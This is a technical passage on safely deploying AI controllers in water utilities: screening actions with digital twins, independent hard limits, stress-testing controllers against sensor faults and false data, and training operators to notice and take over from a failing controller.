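Gopali, Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Agentic Control*, do screen each proposal. They used data from SWaT, an experimental water treatment plant for security research, and simulated attacks that made the level in a tank appear to rise. A language model proposes three ways to drain the tank, and the software estimates the effect of each on a forecast of the level:

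new level at step t = forecast level at step t + μ · min(t + 1, d)

Here μ is the change in level per step, which is negative for draining, and d is the number of steps the draining lasts. In eight of 15 trials, the forecast exceeded the critical level of 1,000 millimetres. In five of those eight, simulating the chosen action brought the forecast back below that level, but nobody opened a valve to test the action in practice.

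The formula is of little use for detecting a bad drain command, because any negative μ lowers the forecast, even if the real valve is stuck. Suppose the forecast is a constant 1,100 millimetres and the model outputs the strongest permitted drain, 60 millimetres per step, for all 24 steps. The predicted final level is −340 millimetres, which is impossible. But the selection rule ranks plans only by their highest predicted level, so this plan would still rank above a gentler one. Gopali and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation is not a plant simulator and suggest replacing it with a calibrated one.

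### Hard limits beneath the twin

In *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, a review of telecoms control, Belter and Głąbowski (2026) argue that a digital twin can predict the likely result of an action, but whether the action should be allowed also depends on current conditions and on what other controllers are doing. In a water network, for example, a twin might correctly predict that closing a valve will keep every pressure within limits, but have no record that a repair crew needs the valve open.

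The usual solution is to add safety limits that work independently of the twin. Belter and Głąbowski discuss the Simplex architecture, which pairs an advanced controller with a simpler safety controller that takes over when it detects unsafe behaviour. A water utility can apply the same principle with PLCs and physical switches. In an earlier example, a faulty meter caused the twin to show a tank level 1.1 metres too low after a day. A check in that twin could pass a command to pump into an almost full tank, but a float switch in the real tank would still stop the pump.

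For this to work, the limit needs its own sensor and logic, and the AI controller must not be able to change either. Vyas and Mercangöz apply this principle in their simulated plant, where a faulty pressure reading can affect the ordinary controls but not the interlocks. They also show that an interlock may not have its intended effect. For example, fully opening a vent valve that has lost most of its capacity will not release enough gas.

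Water systems also have hazards that a hard limit can't handle well. Stopping every pump may protect the equipment, but customers then lose pressure. At a wastewater plant, an ammonia alarm may come too late to save the bacteria. Hard limits are best for dangers that a sensor can detect in time to act, such as an overfull tank. A twin is more useful for delayed effects, but its errors are harder to catch there, so engineers should keep the permitted range of settings narrow.

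An approval should also expire when the conditions it depends on change. Suppose the twin approves a two-hour pump stop on the assumption that demand will stay at 500 m³ an hour, but firefighters then open several hydrants after 20 minutes. The approval no longer applies, even though the original simulation may have been accurate. The software should record the assumed demand with the approval, compare it with each new measurement, and either repeat the simulation or restart the pump when the difference becomes too large.

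## Rehearsing failures in the twin

The runs engineers use to compare two versions of a controller may contain no burst main, dead sensor or long power cut. In a stress test, engineers simulate such a failure in the twin and record how the controller, alarms and fallback perform.

### Turning a hazard into a test

The work starts with a list of hazards, which engineers can compile from incident records, maintenance logs and conversations with operators. They then express each hazard as a change to something the twin simulates:

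| Hazard | Change in the twin | What has to be realistic |
|---|---|---|
| Burst main | Extra outflow that depends on pressure, then valve closures when the repair crew arrives | Pipe connections, valve positions and head loss at high flow |
| Pump failure or power cut | Pumps stop, along with any sensors, PLCs and dosing units on the same supply | Shared power supplies, battery life, restart times and pressure waves |
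| Drought | Falling reservoirs and higher demand over weeks | Water sources, demand and pumping limits at low levels |
| Storm | A surge of muddy river water or diluted sewage | Settling, filters, sludge and overflows |
| Contamination | A substance enters the water, or the treatment bacteria grow more slowly | Flow directions, mixing, reactions and what the sensors can detect |
| Frozen or drifting sensor | The reading is wrong but the water behaves normally | The path from sensor to controller, and any alarm on the same sensor |
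| Lost communications | Messages arrive late or never | What each PLC does when messages stop |
| False data | Plausible but wrong readings reach the controller | Which alarms, screens and backups use the same data |

Small choices in how a failure is modelled can change the result. Suppose a burst main loses 50 litres a second at a pressure of 36 metres. The loss is roughly proportional to the square root of the pressure, so at 16 metres it is about 33 litres a second. If an engineer enters a fixed loss of 50 litres a second, the simulated tanks will empty too quickly when the pressure drops.

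Engineers can't rehearse communication faults with a hydraulic model alone. They can use DHALSIM, which Murillo and colleagues designed to include the digital links between devices.

To rehearse sensor faults, the twin has to keep the sensor's reading separate from the true value. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) does this for forecasting models by adding noise, drift, stuck readings or gaps to a model's inputs, one fault at a time, and scoring the forecast against what really happened. The benchmark leaves out closed-loop effects, but a controller test has to include them because a wrong reading changes how the controller runs the pumps, which then changes the water system itself.

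Engineers can start each hazard at a mild level and make it more severe until the controller fails. *Degradation-Aware Pumping Control of Variable-Speed Pumped Storage via Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied the assumed severity of equipment degradation at a hydropower plant from 0.7 to 1.3 times its normal value, without retraining the controllers. Under stress, the mean absolute error of the reinforcement learning controller grew by at most 3.15%, compared with 11.58% for a conventional controller.

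Some researchers turn such a series into a single score. *Stochastic stress-testing approach for assessing resilience of urban water systems* (2021) orders scenarios by severity, plots the system's reliability in each, and defines resilience as the area under the curve, on a scale from 0 to 1. If reliability is 1, 0.95, 0.8 and 0.4 at four evenly spaced severities, the area is about 0.82. A system with a reliability of 0.82 at every severity would get the same score without any sudden collapse, so the curve is more useful than the score.

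Engineers should set the pass criteria before the first run and apply them to the true state of the simulated water. They should also identify scenarios in which no controller could prevent failure. If the tank holds six hours of water and both pumps lose power for eight, it will run dry whatever the controller does. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) counts a failure only if a second, independently trained controller succeeds in the same scenario. This can discard avoidable failures when both controllers share a weakness. A utility could instead check whether a failure was avoidable by using an optimiser that is given the whole scenario in advance.

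### A frozen tank-level sensor

Faults and missing values often spoil sensor data in water networks, according to *Data Recovery Methods for Sensor Data in Water Distribution Systems* (2025). The following test uses illustrative numbers and the 1,600 m² tank from earlier sections, which has a maximum level of 10 metres and a 3-metre emergency reserve. Customers draw 1,200 m³ an hour during the day, and each of two pumps delivers 720 m³ an hour. The level falls by (1,200 − 720) / 1,600 = 0.3 metres an hour with one pump running and rises by 0.15 metres an hour with both.

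At 06:00 the level is 6 metres, and the AI controller is running one pump because electricity is expensive. On a normal day it starts the second pump at 09:20, when the level reaches 5 metres. In the test, the sensor freezes at 06:00. Each hour the controller predicts that the level will fall to 5.7 metres, but then receives another reading of 6 metres, so it never starts the second pump.

| Time | Frozen reading (m) | True level without the fault (m) | True level with the fault (m) | True level with the fault and a better alarm (m) |
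|---|---|---|---|---|
| 06:00 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 08:00 | 6.0 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 10:00 | 6.0 | 5.1 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| 12:00 | 6.0 | 5.4 | 4.2 | 6.0 |
| 14:00 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 3.6 | 6.3 |
| 16:00 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 6.6 |

The low-level alarm is set at 3.5 metres, but it doesn't sound because it relies on the frozen sensor. At 16:00 the water level drops into the tank's emergency reserve, while the operators' screens still show 6 metres.

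The flow meters show more water leaving than entering, so comparing the sensor with the twin should reveal the fault. The alarm will miss it, however, if the twin corrects its level every hour with the gain of 0.8 used earlier and the alarm sounds only when the prediction differs from the sensor by more than 0.5 metres. The first difference is 0.3 metres, and because each correction removes most of the difference, later ones approach only 0.375 metres. The twin's own level also becomes wrong, settling 7.5 centimetres below the frozen reading after each correction.

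An alarm on the total of recent corrections works better. The total is 0.24 metres at 07:00 and reaches 0.53 metres at 08:00, above a threshold of 0.5 metres. If the alarm counts only the last six hours, an outlet meter that reads 5% wrong adds about 0.2 metres and doesn't set it off.

When this alarm sounds, the fallback ignores the sensor and runs both pumps until somebody measures the tank. By 22:00 the level is 7.5 metres. If demand then drops to 400 m³ an hour, the level rises by 0.65 metres an hour and the tank overflows shortly before 02:00. Staff therefore have almost 18 hours to measure the tank before it overflows, and the fallback needs a time limit.

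Engineers can trace the original failure by rerunning the day with one change at a time. If they send the controller the true level, it starts the second pump at 09:20 and the tank stays safe, so pump capacity was not the problem. If they keep the frozen reading but add the new alarm, the tank also stays safe, so whether the controller is acceptable depends on which alarm is used with it.

Other versions of the fault need separate runs. A sensor that freezes at 4 metres at night could keep both pumps running until the tank overflows about nine hours later, which an ordinary EPANET simulation would not show. Slow drift is harder to detect. A sensor that drifts by 5 centimetres a day is a metre wrong after 20 days, but each hourly correction is only about 2 millimetres, far less than a small meter error would cause. Staff would need a second sensor or regular manual readings to catch it.

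### Published stress tests of water controllers

The published test closest to this example is in Salaorni's master's thesis, *Optimal Real-Time Control of a Water Distribution System undergoing cyber-attacks*. Salaorni trained reinforcement learning controllers in DHALSIM to switch two pumps in Anytown, a standard test network with two tanks. The reward favoured meeting demand and penalised overfull tanks and frequent switching. Each controller then ran for four simulated weeks with different demand. In every week, the controller received false tank levels during three 18-hour periods. One tank appeared almost empty in the first period, the other almost full in the second, and both almost empty in the third.

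The "uninformed" controller had trained only in normal conditions. The "informed" one had also trained with false readings and received a signal whenever readings were false, as if the utility had a perfect detector. The table shows the share of demand each controller met and Salaorni's assessment of the overflow risk with false readings.

| Demand | Uninformed, normal readings | Uninformed, false readings | Informed, false readings |
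|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 0.864 | 0.864, high risk | 0.953, low risk |
| Low | 0.864 | 0.863, high risk | 0.947, low risk |
| Middle | 0.859 | 0.860, moderate risk | 0.931, low risk |
| High | 0.854 | 0.854, low risk | 0.902, very low risk |

The false readings seem to have made almost no difference to the uninformed controller, but Salaorni warns that the score is unreliable because the readings also affected its calculation. In the weeks with lower demand, the controller's reward rose quickly while both tanks appeared almost empty, because the overflow penalty also used the false levels.

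The informed controller did better, but the experiment can't show that the warning signal was the reason. The two controllers also trained differently, and the uninformed one already had a high overflow risk in normal weeks with low demand. Salaorni observed that the informed controller seemed to ignore the attacks. It mostly ran one pump at a time, which may be a better policy for this network. A fairer test would add a controller that trained with false readings but received no warning, and score all three on the true water levels. Each controller trained on only 50 simulated weeks, so longer training might also change the results.

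More recent work covers parts of the problem. *Gym4ReaL* (2025) provides an EPANET-based environment for training pump controllers and compares a learned controller with simple rules, including ones that respond to tank level. It scores the controllers on meeting demand and avoiding overflow, and reports that the learned one behaved more consistently. *Neuro-Symbolic Pump Scheduling* warns that reinforcement learning controllers can save money but still occasionally violate safety limits in use.

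Ürkmez, Kallesøe and colleagues (2025), in *A Robust Predictive Control Method for Pump Scheduling in Water Distribution Networks*, tested model predictive control on a model of the network in Randers, Denmark. Their controller allows for errors in its demand forecast and model, up to limits they estimated from simulations and demand data. It stayed within the network's constraints better than ordinary predictive control, at comparable cost. Such protection depends on errors staying within those limits. In the frozen-sensor example, the error grows by 0.3 metres every hour and would eventually exceed any reasonable limit.

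Sensor faults can also affect a learned twin. Simethy and colleagues removed recent readings from the data that CCSS-RS uses to estimate the plant's condition. A short outage of one sensor raised the error in predicted ammonia by 2.2%. The longest outage of several sensors raised it by 6.3% and raised the nitrate error by 9.6%. They conclude that users should trust a rollout less after a long outage of several sensors. Their test used missing readings, which software can easily recognise, but a frozen or false reading could do more damage.

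WNTR, EPANET's Python resilience tool, can model leaks and other damage, but it normally runs a whole simulation without pausing. Salaorni therefore replaced it in DHALSIM with software that pauses at each time step so that the controller can act.

*TwinAI-Demo*, by Locatelli, Spadaccino and colleagues, presents a version of WNTR that accepts changes during a run. A user can add a leak, close a valve or isolate a pipe and see the effect immediately. The user can also pause the simulation and copy its state into several branches to compare different responses to the same burst. A reinforcement learning controller can try to isolate leaks while keeping customers supplied. The demonstration is evidence that the tool works, but the paper gives no measurements of water saved or customers cut off, so it doesn't show whether the controller is effective.

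### Three ways to look for failures

Even a short list of hazards can produce more combinations than engineers have time to run. With 12 hazards at three severities each, there are 594 combinations of two hazards and 5,940 combinations of three. Salaorni's faster computer needed about 40 minutes to simulate a week. At that speed, simulating a week for every pair would take 16 days, and doing the same for every triple would take more than five months.

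Expert scenarios are the best starting point because people who run the plant know which events have caused trouble before. These people can also suggest sensible combinations of events, such as a storm that cuts the power. But experts tend to choose events they can imagine, and a neural network may fail in a situation that looks easy.

Random sampling includes combinations that nobody would choose, and its results can be turned directly into a failure rate if the scenarios occur as often as they do in reality. However, it can miss rare failures. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained controllers to keep a simulated humanoid standing. A typical controller fell in about one of 110,000 random tests, so 100,000 tests would have had about a 40% chance of finding no failure.

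The third approach is a search that uses each result to choose the next scenario. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, explain how a measure of safety can guide it. For the tank, the measure could be the smallest margin above the emergency reserve during a run:

margin = minimum over time of (true level − 3 metres)

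A negative margin is a failure, and a small positive one suggests that similar scenarios are worth trying. With the frozen sensor and 10% higher demand, the tank falls to its reserve at 14:00 instead of 16:00, so the search would move towards hotter days. If the measure combines metres of water with milligrams of chlorine, engineers need to put them on a common scale, or the larger numbers will dominate.

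The controller's own reward is often a poor guide to where it will fail. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) point out in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* that a well-trained controller earns a high reward almost everywhere, so the reward gives little help in choosing what to test. Their method starts with tasks that people know to be difficult and then spreads the tests evenly. It cut testing effort by more than half compared with random sampling.

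Uesato and colleagues used failures from earlier stages of training to predict where the finished controller would fail. Using these predictions, they found a failure in a humanoid controller after a median of 33 tests, about 3,100 times fewer than with random sampling. For a simulated car, they needed 198 times fewer tests. A utility that trains its own controller could record failures during training and use them in the same way. The method works less well if the finished controller fails in ways that its earlier versions did not.

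A search can also find many versions of the same failure. Kang and colleagues gave five search methods and random sampling 12 hours each to find crashes by a simulated self-driving car. The search that found the most crashes averaged 291, compared with 157 for random sampling, but its crashes fell into only two groups of similar behaviour, compared with about six for random sampling. On two simpler tasks, random sampling found more crashes than four of the five searches. The methods also had very little overlap in the starting conditions that led to crashes, so a utility should use more than one method.

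A slow twin also limits the number of scenarios a search can try. *DreamTest* (2026) uses a learned simulator to predict which scenarios will fail, then checks the most likely failures in the original simulator. A water utility could do the same with DHALSIM, but it should also run some scenarios that the learned simulator rates as safe.

### Estimating a failure rate after a search

A search selects dangerous scenarios more often than they occur in practice, so the share of its scenarios that end in failure is not the controller's actual failure rate. In the self-driving tests, with the same controller, 15.2% of the best search's scenarios ended in a crash, compared with 6.6% of the random ones.

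Importance sampling corrects for this if engineers know how likely each scenario was to enter the test. Let p(x) be the probability of scenario x in reality and q(x) its probability in the test. For N runs, the estimated failure rate is

P = (1/N) · Σ F(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where F is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it doesn't. Each failure counts for less if the test made its scenario more common than it really is.

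For example, suppose that storms occur on 2% of days but make up half of 1,000 simulated days. The controller fails on 40 of the 500 storm days and on one of the 500 ordinary days. A storm failure has a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, and an ordinary failure has a weight of 0.98/0.5 = 1.96. The estimate is

P = (40 × 0.04 + 1 × 1.96) / 1,000 = 0.36%

This is a little more than one failure a year. The uncorrected result, 41 failures in 1,000 days, would suggest 15 a year.

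The single ordinary failure contributes more to the estimate than the 40 storm failures together. Without it, the estimate would be 0.16%. Corso and colleagues warn that weights as large as this failure's make an estimate unreliable, so the utility should simulate more ordinary days before relying on either number.

The formula also requires every scenario that could cause a failure to have some chance of entering the test. If the test contained only storms, no weighting could account for failures on ordinary days. If engineers keep adjusting scenarios until the controller fails, they don't know q and can't make the correction. *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023) cautions that probabilities may be misleading when a simulation speeds up the search for rare failures. A utility can avoid the problem by using a search to find weaknesses and a separate random test to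 estimate how often the final controller fails.

### Extreme conditions and hazards nobody listed

Stress tests rely on the twin in the conditions where engineers have had the least chance to check it. For example, a twin that leaves out the blocked fitting described earlier could make a burst look safe in rehearsal.

If a controller fails in an extreme scenario, that is a reason to inspect the controller and the model, and often to take measurements on site. A pass is weak evidence that the controller would cope unless the utility has validated the twin in similar conditions. The twin also has to cover the whole chain of events. *Stress-Testing Framework for Urban Water Systems* links models of water sources, the pipe network and household demand, so that a drought can affect both supply and household use in the same simulation.

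No list of hazards can be complete, but a utility can partly make up for this by testing the effects of faults without specifying their causes. A tank reading could be wrong because of ice, a software update, a damaged cable or something nobody has considered, but the controller receives the same wrong number. With 27 sensors and four faults for each (frozen, too high, too low and missing), 108 runs would cover every single-sensor fault of these kinds at one severity and time of day. Engineers can do the same for pumps, valves and communication links.

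This still doesn't cover physical effects that the model leaves out. Corso and colleagues describe ways to measure how thoroughly a set of tests covers the possible scenarios, which can help engineers decide when to stop testing. Such a measure includes only the disturbances or states that engineers have defined, so a set of tests can cover all of them and still miss a toxic discharge if the twin can't represent one.

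### Tampering with the twin and its data

Tampering with a twin's data or model can also make it misleading. In *The Dark Side of Digital Twins*, Homaei, González Morales and colleagues (2025) tested the demand forecaster in a twin for a Spanish water network. Small deliberate changes to the forecaster's inputs raised its average percentage error from about 25% to almost 36%. The error was large even before the changes, so operators might easily mistake the increase for an unusual week.

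The experiment measured only the forecasts, so it doesn't show whether customers would have lost water. It also assumed that the person making the changes fully knew the model. Restricting access to the model would make such changes harder. Homaei and colleagues also recommend secure data connections, software that detects unusual inputs, and training the forecaster on altered data.

A utility's stress tests should include sending the same false reading to the controller and the twin. If the twin accepts the reading, as it did with the frozen tank sensor, checking the controller's actions in the twin may not catch the wrong ones. The alarm then needs an independent measurement, such as a reading staff take at the tank.

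The test twin also needs protection, because a changed tank size or pressure limit could let an unsafe controller pass. Before each series of tests, engineers can repeat a few of the simple calculations they used to verify the twin. If an answer has changed, they should find out why before trusting the twin's results.

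## Training operators to supervise and replace an AI controller

When an AI controller fails, an operator often has to take over, as at K-water's plants. These operators get little practice running the plant themselves, and most of it comes when conditions are bad. A digital twin can give them more practice because an instructor can simulate controller failures as often as necessary.

### How automation changes the job

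*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in process plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to the operator. These tend to be the difficult ones, and automation has removed the daily work that used to prepare operators for them.

Manual control is one of the skills that operators lose without practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. After several years of only watching the plant, an experienced operator may control it like a beginner. Yet operators usually take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than on a normal day.

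Operators also lose track of the plant's current condition. Bainbridge notes that people who control a process by hand may come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it is doing. An operator who suddenly has to replace an AI controller hasn't had that time and must act on very little information.

Even a highly motivated person can't effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it, so operators have to rely mostly on alarms. A good controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose customers draw a steady 1,200 m³ an hour from a tank, two pumps can together supply 1,440, and a leak grows by 20 m³ an hour every day. The controller can keep the tank level normal for 12 days by pumping more. On the 13th day, the pumps have no spare capacity left and the level starts to fall.

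Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand. The Dutch water company PWN was in this position in 2011, when the youngest of its 17 operation supervisors was 42 (Worm, 2012, *Integration of drinking water treatment plant process models*). These supervisors had adapted to automation gradually, but their successors would not have that background. A newcomer needed two years of education and training to work independently.

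### Experiments on overreliance and takeover

People often follow incorrect advice from an AI system. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested this with tutoring decisions, showing some participants the AI's suggested answer without an explanation. When the suggestion was wrong, professional tutors answered incorrectly 66% of the time and people recruited online 76% of the time. Participants who saw no suggestions did significantly better on the same questions. Tutoring is very different from water treatment, but the result suggests that expertise gives only modest protection against incorrect advice.

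*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* describes an experiment in which participants diagnosed faults in a simulated process with the help of an automated aid. The aid worked perfectly for several trials, then either stopped working or gave a wrong answer. Accuracy fell much further when the aid was wrong than when it stopped working. An operator may therefore find it easier to deal with a controller that crashes than one that keeps sending plausible but harmful commands.

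According to research summarised in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people are more likely to miss an automated system's failure when the system rarely fails. They detect more failures when the system is less reliable, but still fewer than when they do the task by hand.

Studies of drivers often focus on the first moments after a takeover. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026), for example, recorded drivers' responses in a full-scale simulator during the first seconds after they resumed control. Water operators usually have longer to respond. In the frozen-sensor example from the previous section, the tank took ten hours to fall to its emergency reserve, but most of that time can pass before anyone notices the fault.

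Pressure from other people can also affect a takeover. Kluge, Silbert and colleagues (2019), in *Retention of a standard operating procedure under the influence of social stress*, put some of 76 engineering students through a mock job interview and mental arithmetic in front of an unfriendly panel. The students then had to start up a simulated wastewater plant while regularly checking the level in one tank. Stress made them worse at checking the tank but did not reduce the plant's output. An operator with a worried manager in the room might complete the emergency procedure but miss a second problem.

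### A training session with a hidden fault

The frozen sensor makes a good training exercise. The instructor loads an ordinary weekday at 04:00, with the AI controller in charge, and runs the twin at ten times real speed. The trainee has the usual SCADA screens and some routine work, such as recording chlorine results. The routine work matters because people are most likely to neglect to monitor automation when other tasks compete for their attention, according to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*.

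The controller works normally for two simulated hours. At 06:00 the instructor freezes the level sensor at 6 metres without telling the trainee. As in the earlier test, the true level then falls by 0.3 metres an hour, and the controller doesn't start the second pump.

Suppose the trainee notices at 11:00 that far more water is leaving the tank than entering it, although the displayed level hasn't changed. The true level is now 4.5 metres. The trainee switches the controller to manual, starts the second pump and asks a colleague to measure the water level in the tank. The true level begins to rise, and the emergency reserve is safe.

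The instructor should also ask what the trainee thinks went wrong, since starting the pump would have been the right response to several other faults. A trainee who blames the outlet meter might soon hand control back to the AI, which could then stop the second pump again because it is still reading the frozen sensor.

In the debriefing, the instructor restores the twin's saved state from 07:00 and displays the true level beside the sensor reading. By then, the level calculated from the flow meters had already fallen by 0.3 metres. The trainee can explain which screens seemed important at the time, then rerun the day from that point and try another response. They should also practise returning control to the AI, which requires first repairing the sensor and resetting any old values in the controller's memory.

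In another version of the session, an alarm on the twin's corrections sounds at 08:00 and the trainee has to work out why. Most sessions should probably work this way, because training can teach people how to respond to an alarm but can't do much about the half-hour limit on attention.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to record it | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detection | Time from the start of the fault to the trainee's first report or response | 5 simulated hours, or 30 minutes at the desk |
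| Correct diagnosis | Compare the cause the trainee names with the hidden fault | Correct if the trainee names the level sensor |
| Unnecessary takeovers | Count takeovers in runs where the controller was working properly | Requires separate runs without a fault |
| Limit violations | Check the true values in the twin, not the displayed ones | None, since the level never fell below 4.5 metres |
| Retained skill | Score the first unaided attempt at a similar fault months later | Repeat with a different tank or sensor |

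Both detection times in the example may differ from how long the trainee would take at the plant. A trainee may look at the level every few minutes whatever the speed of the simulation, so five simulated hours at ten times real speed doesn't mean the trainee would need five hours at the plant. The trainee also knows that an exercise may contain a fault, and will probably be more alert than on a quiet night shift.

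Unnecessary takeovers have to be part of the score because a trainee who takes over in every run will catch every fault. Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse such decisions, combines the two in one number:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of faulty runs in which the trainee takes over, F is the share of normal runs in which the trainee takes over, and z converts each share to a position on the standard normal curve. A trainee with H = 0.9 and F = 0.1 scores 2.6, while one with the same H but F = 0.6 scores 1.0. If each trainee completes only ten runs of each kind, one different decision can change the score noticeably, so the score is more useful for comparing training methods than for ranking individuals.

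### Why trainees also need to see the AI succeed

If nearly every session contains a failure, trainees will learn to expect one. Suppose a certain mismatch between flow and level readings appears in 90% of shifts with a faulty sensor and in 5% of normal shifts. If half of all training runs contain a faulty sensor, the mismatch indicates a fault about 95% of the time. If only one shift in 200 at the real plant has a faulty sensor, the mismatch indicates a fault about 8% of the time. An operator who took over whenever the mismatch appeared would be wrong about 11 times out of 12.

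Trainees need practice runs in which the AI does something unusual for a good reason, such as filling a tank early because electricity will soon be expensive. They also need to know how often faults really occur, because faults are more common in training than in real operation. If one session in 200 has a fault in real operation, no utility has time to match that rate by running 199 normal sessions for each faulty one. Checking a second reading before taking over is also a good habit to teach, since unusual behavior may not be a fault.

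Bad experiences with automation seem to affect people more than good ones. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with an automated aid before it failed, and found that the failures had the stronger effects. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often just to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

Too much distrust also causes problems. *Understanding Is Key* describes research in which operators preferred manual control when they were more confident in themselves than in the automation. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She also cites an experiment in which people performed worse with a computer's help because they made the decisions themselves anyway and then also had to check the computer.

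Seeing an automated aid fail during training helps operators catch later failures, though perhaps only failures of the same kind. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people operate a simulated process with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. Some participants experienced missed alarms during training, while others were only told that failures might happen. Those who had experienced missed alarms were later less likely to overlook a problem when the aid raised no alarm, but just as likely to follow a wrong diagnosis.

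A utility's training sessions should therefore include wrong recommendations as well as missing alarms. This is probably not enough. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent people, including experts, from following faulty decision aids. A utility still needs independent alarms and hard limits, however well it trains its staff.

### Changi, Replica and other water projects

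The engineering company Jacobs and Singapore's water agency, PUB, built the twin of the Changi plant partly to improve operator training. The plant treats about 920,000 m³ of used water a day. The twin combines Replica, which simulates flows and controls, with Sumo, which simulates the biology. It receives about 1,200 kinds of plant data. Every day it simulates three problems: the loss of a treatment basin, the loss of a settling tank, and a restriction on removing surplus sludge. An instructor could easily turn these simulations into exercises.

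Published accounts of the Changi twin give different impressions of how important training was. *Water Reuse and Recovery Facility Connected Digital Twin Case Study* (2021) lists three main functions: comparing predictions with measurements, evaluating scenarios and forecasting up to five days ahead. Johnson, Kadiyala and colleagues (2022), in *Digital Twin Development Implementation, and Results for the Changi WRP, Singapore*, include offline operator training among its functions. In IWA's *What can we learn from an industry-first Digital Twin?*, a member of the Jacobs team writes that the twin "could serve as a platform for operator training". None of them reports how many operators trained on it or how much they learned. In 2022 the twin had no authority to control the plant, so operators weren't yet supervising software that controlled it.

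Jacobs also sells Replica for other treatment plants. Trainees work at control screens connected to a virtual plant, so they can practise with the plant's control logic before start-up. In *Replica for Water*, Jacobs promises fewer start-up errors, faster commissioning and better-prepared operators, but gives no figures. The operators at Al Khobar also trained in a simulation before start-up, again without a comparison group.

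Other companies offer similar products. Hydromantis describes a course for operators in Belleville, Ontario, and an annual contest in which wastewater operators solve problems on its simulator. ABB planned simulator training for staff at Singapore's Tuas plant. Snowling, Ross and colleagues (2016) present case studies from treatment plants and consider simulators useful alongside other ways of passing on retiring staff's knowledge.

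All this is testimony, mostly from companies that sell simulators. It is good evidence that utilities want such training, and managers still get advice to provide it, for example in Newton's July 2026 trade column, *Building The Augmented Operator*. This testimony can't show whether people who trained on a simulator handle a failure better than people who trained another way.

### An experiment with water operators

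Worm came closest to a controlled study, with eight water operators and eight students. They used Waterspot, a simulator of a Dutch treatment works that softens water by making calcium carbonate crystallise on grains of sand. Each participant had to keep the water's hardness, pH and tendency to form scale within limits by changing the number of active reactors and the doses of caustic soda and carbon dioxide.

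The operators and four of the students trained at 60 times real speed, so a 20-minute run covered 20 hours. The other four students trained at real speed. After three training runs, everyone completed two test runs at real speed, the first with a familiar disturbance and the second with a new one.

Participants who trained at high speed made significantly smaller errors in their third run than in their first. In the test with the new disturbance, the students who had trained at high speed chose better final settings than the other students and made about half as many adjustments, averaging 16 compared with 33. The familiar disturbance produced no significant difference between the two groups.

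Faster simulation makes sense for slow processes because trainees can see the results of their decisions before the session ends. But the high-speed students practised on 12 disturbances and the others on six, so the experiment can't separate the effect of speed from that of extra practice. The two significant results could also be due to chance, because each group had only four people and there were six comparisons between the groups. Both p-values were about 0.02, whereas a standard correction for six comparisons would require a value below about 0.008.

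Worm tested the participants in the same simulator that had trained them and didn't test them again months later. The participants also controlled the process themselves instead of supervising an AI. No published controlled study seems to have tested whether a twin teaches water operators to notice a failing AI controller and take over from it.

### How quickly people forget

The best evidence on forgetting comes from experiments on students. In *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, Frank and Kluge (2018) ran three experiments, each teaching 80 engineering students to start up a simulated wastewater plant. The basic procedure had 13 steps. A week later, some students practised it again for about 30 minutes with the manual, some took a test or did written exercises, and some did nothing. Two weeks after the original training, all had to start the plant without help. The table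 gives the average share of possible mistakes that students made.

| Task | No refresher, after training | No refresher, two weeks later | Practice, after training | Practice, two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence of steps | 11% | 53% | 20% | 26% |
| Steps that depend on plant conditions | 25% | 67% | 13% | 35% |
| Two sequences at once | 27% | 64% | 24% | 35% |

The increases exaggerate forgetting somewhat because Frank and Kluge took the first result from each student's best of four attempts, but the later result from only the first attempt. This affects every group, so comparisons between groups are still fair. Practice generally worked better than the other refreshers, although not every difference was statistically significant.

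Operators who work at a plant every day would probably forget less than students who had spent two hours with a simulator, but some emergency procedures go unused for years. In medicine, Sullivan, Elshenawy and colleagues (2019) report in *Acquiring and Maintaining Technical Skills Using Simulation* that simulation helps prevent skills from fading, but that there is little consensus on how often to repeat the training. A utility could test different staff one, three and six months after training and schedule refreshers before performance drops too far.

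Vogel, Conein and colleagues (2025), in *What should I do now?*, studied refresher training in the chemical industry itself. The 24 trainee technicians made fewer errors and responded faster after using a virtual reality simulation of emergencies. Worm cites experiments in which accelerated simulator training improved military pilots' performance and helped them retain their skills. The process-control experiments described here all measured people in simulated or practice tasks, so they do not directly estimate how many real incidents such training would prevent.

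### How realistic the simulator has to be

Training specialists distinguish several kinds of fidelity. Physical fidelity is how much a simulator looks and feels like the real control room. Functional fidelity is how closely its responses match the real plant's. Psychological fidelity is how closely the trainee's task resembles the real one in the attention, judgement and pressure it involves. A virtual reality model with photographic detail has little functional fidelity if its ammonia level responds wrongly to changes in aeration.

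A simple simulator can be enough to teach diagnosis, because the trainee mainly needs to recognise a pattern. For the frozen sensor, a printed chart of two hours of flows and levels contains the essential clue, and a detailed 3D model of the pumps would add nothing. Waterspot had simplified control screens, and Frank and Kluge's simulator showed a plant with only about a dozen tanks.

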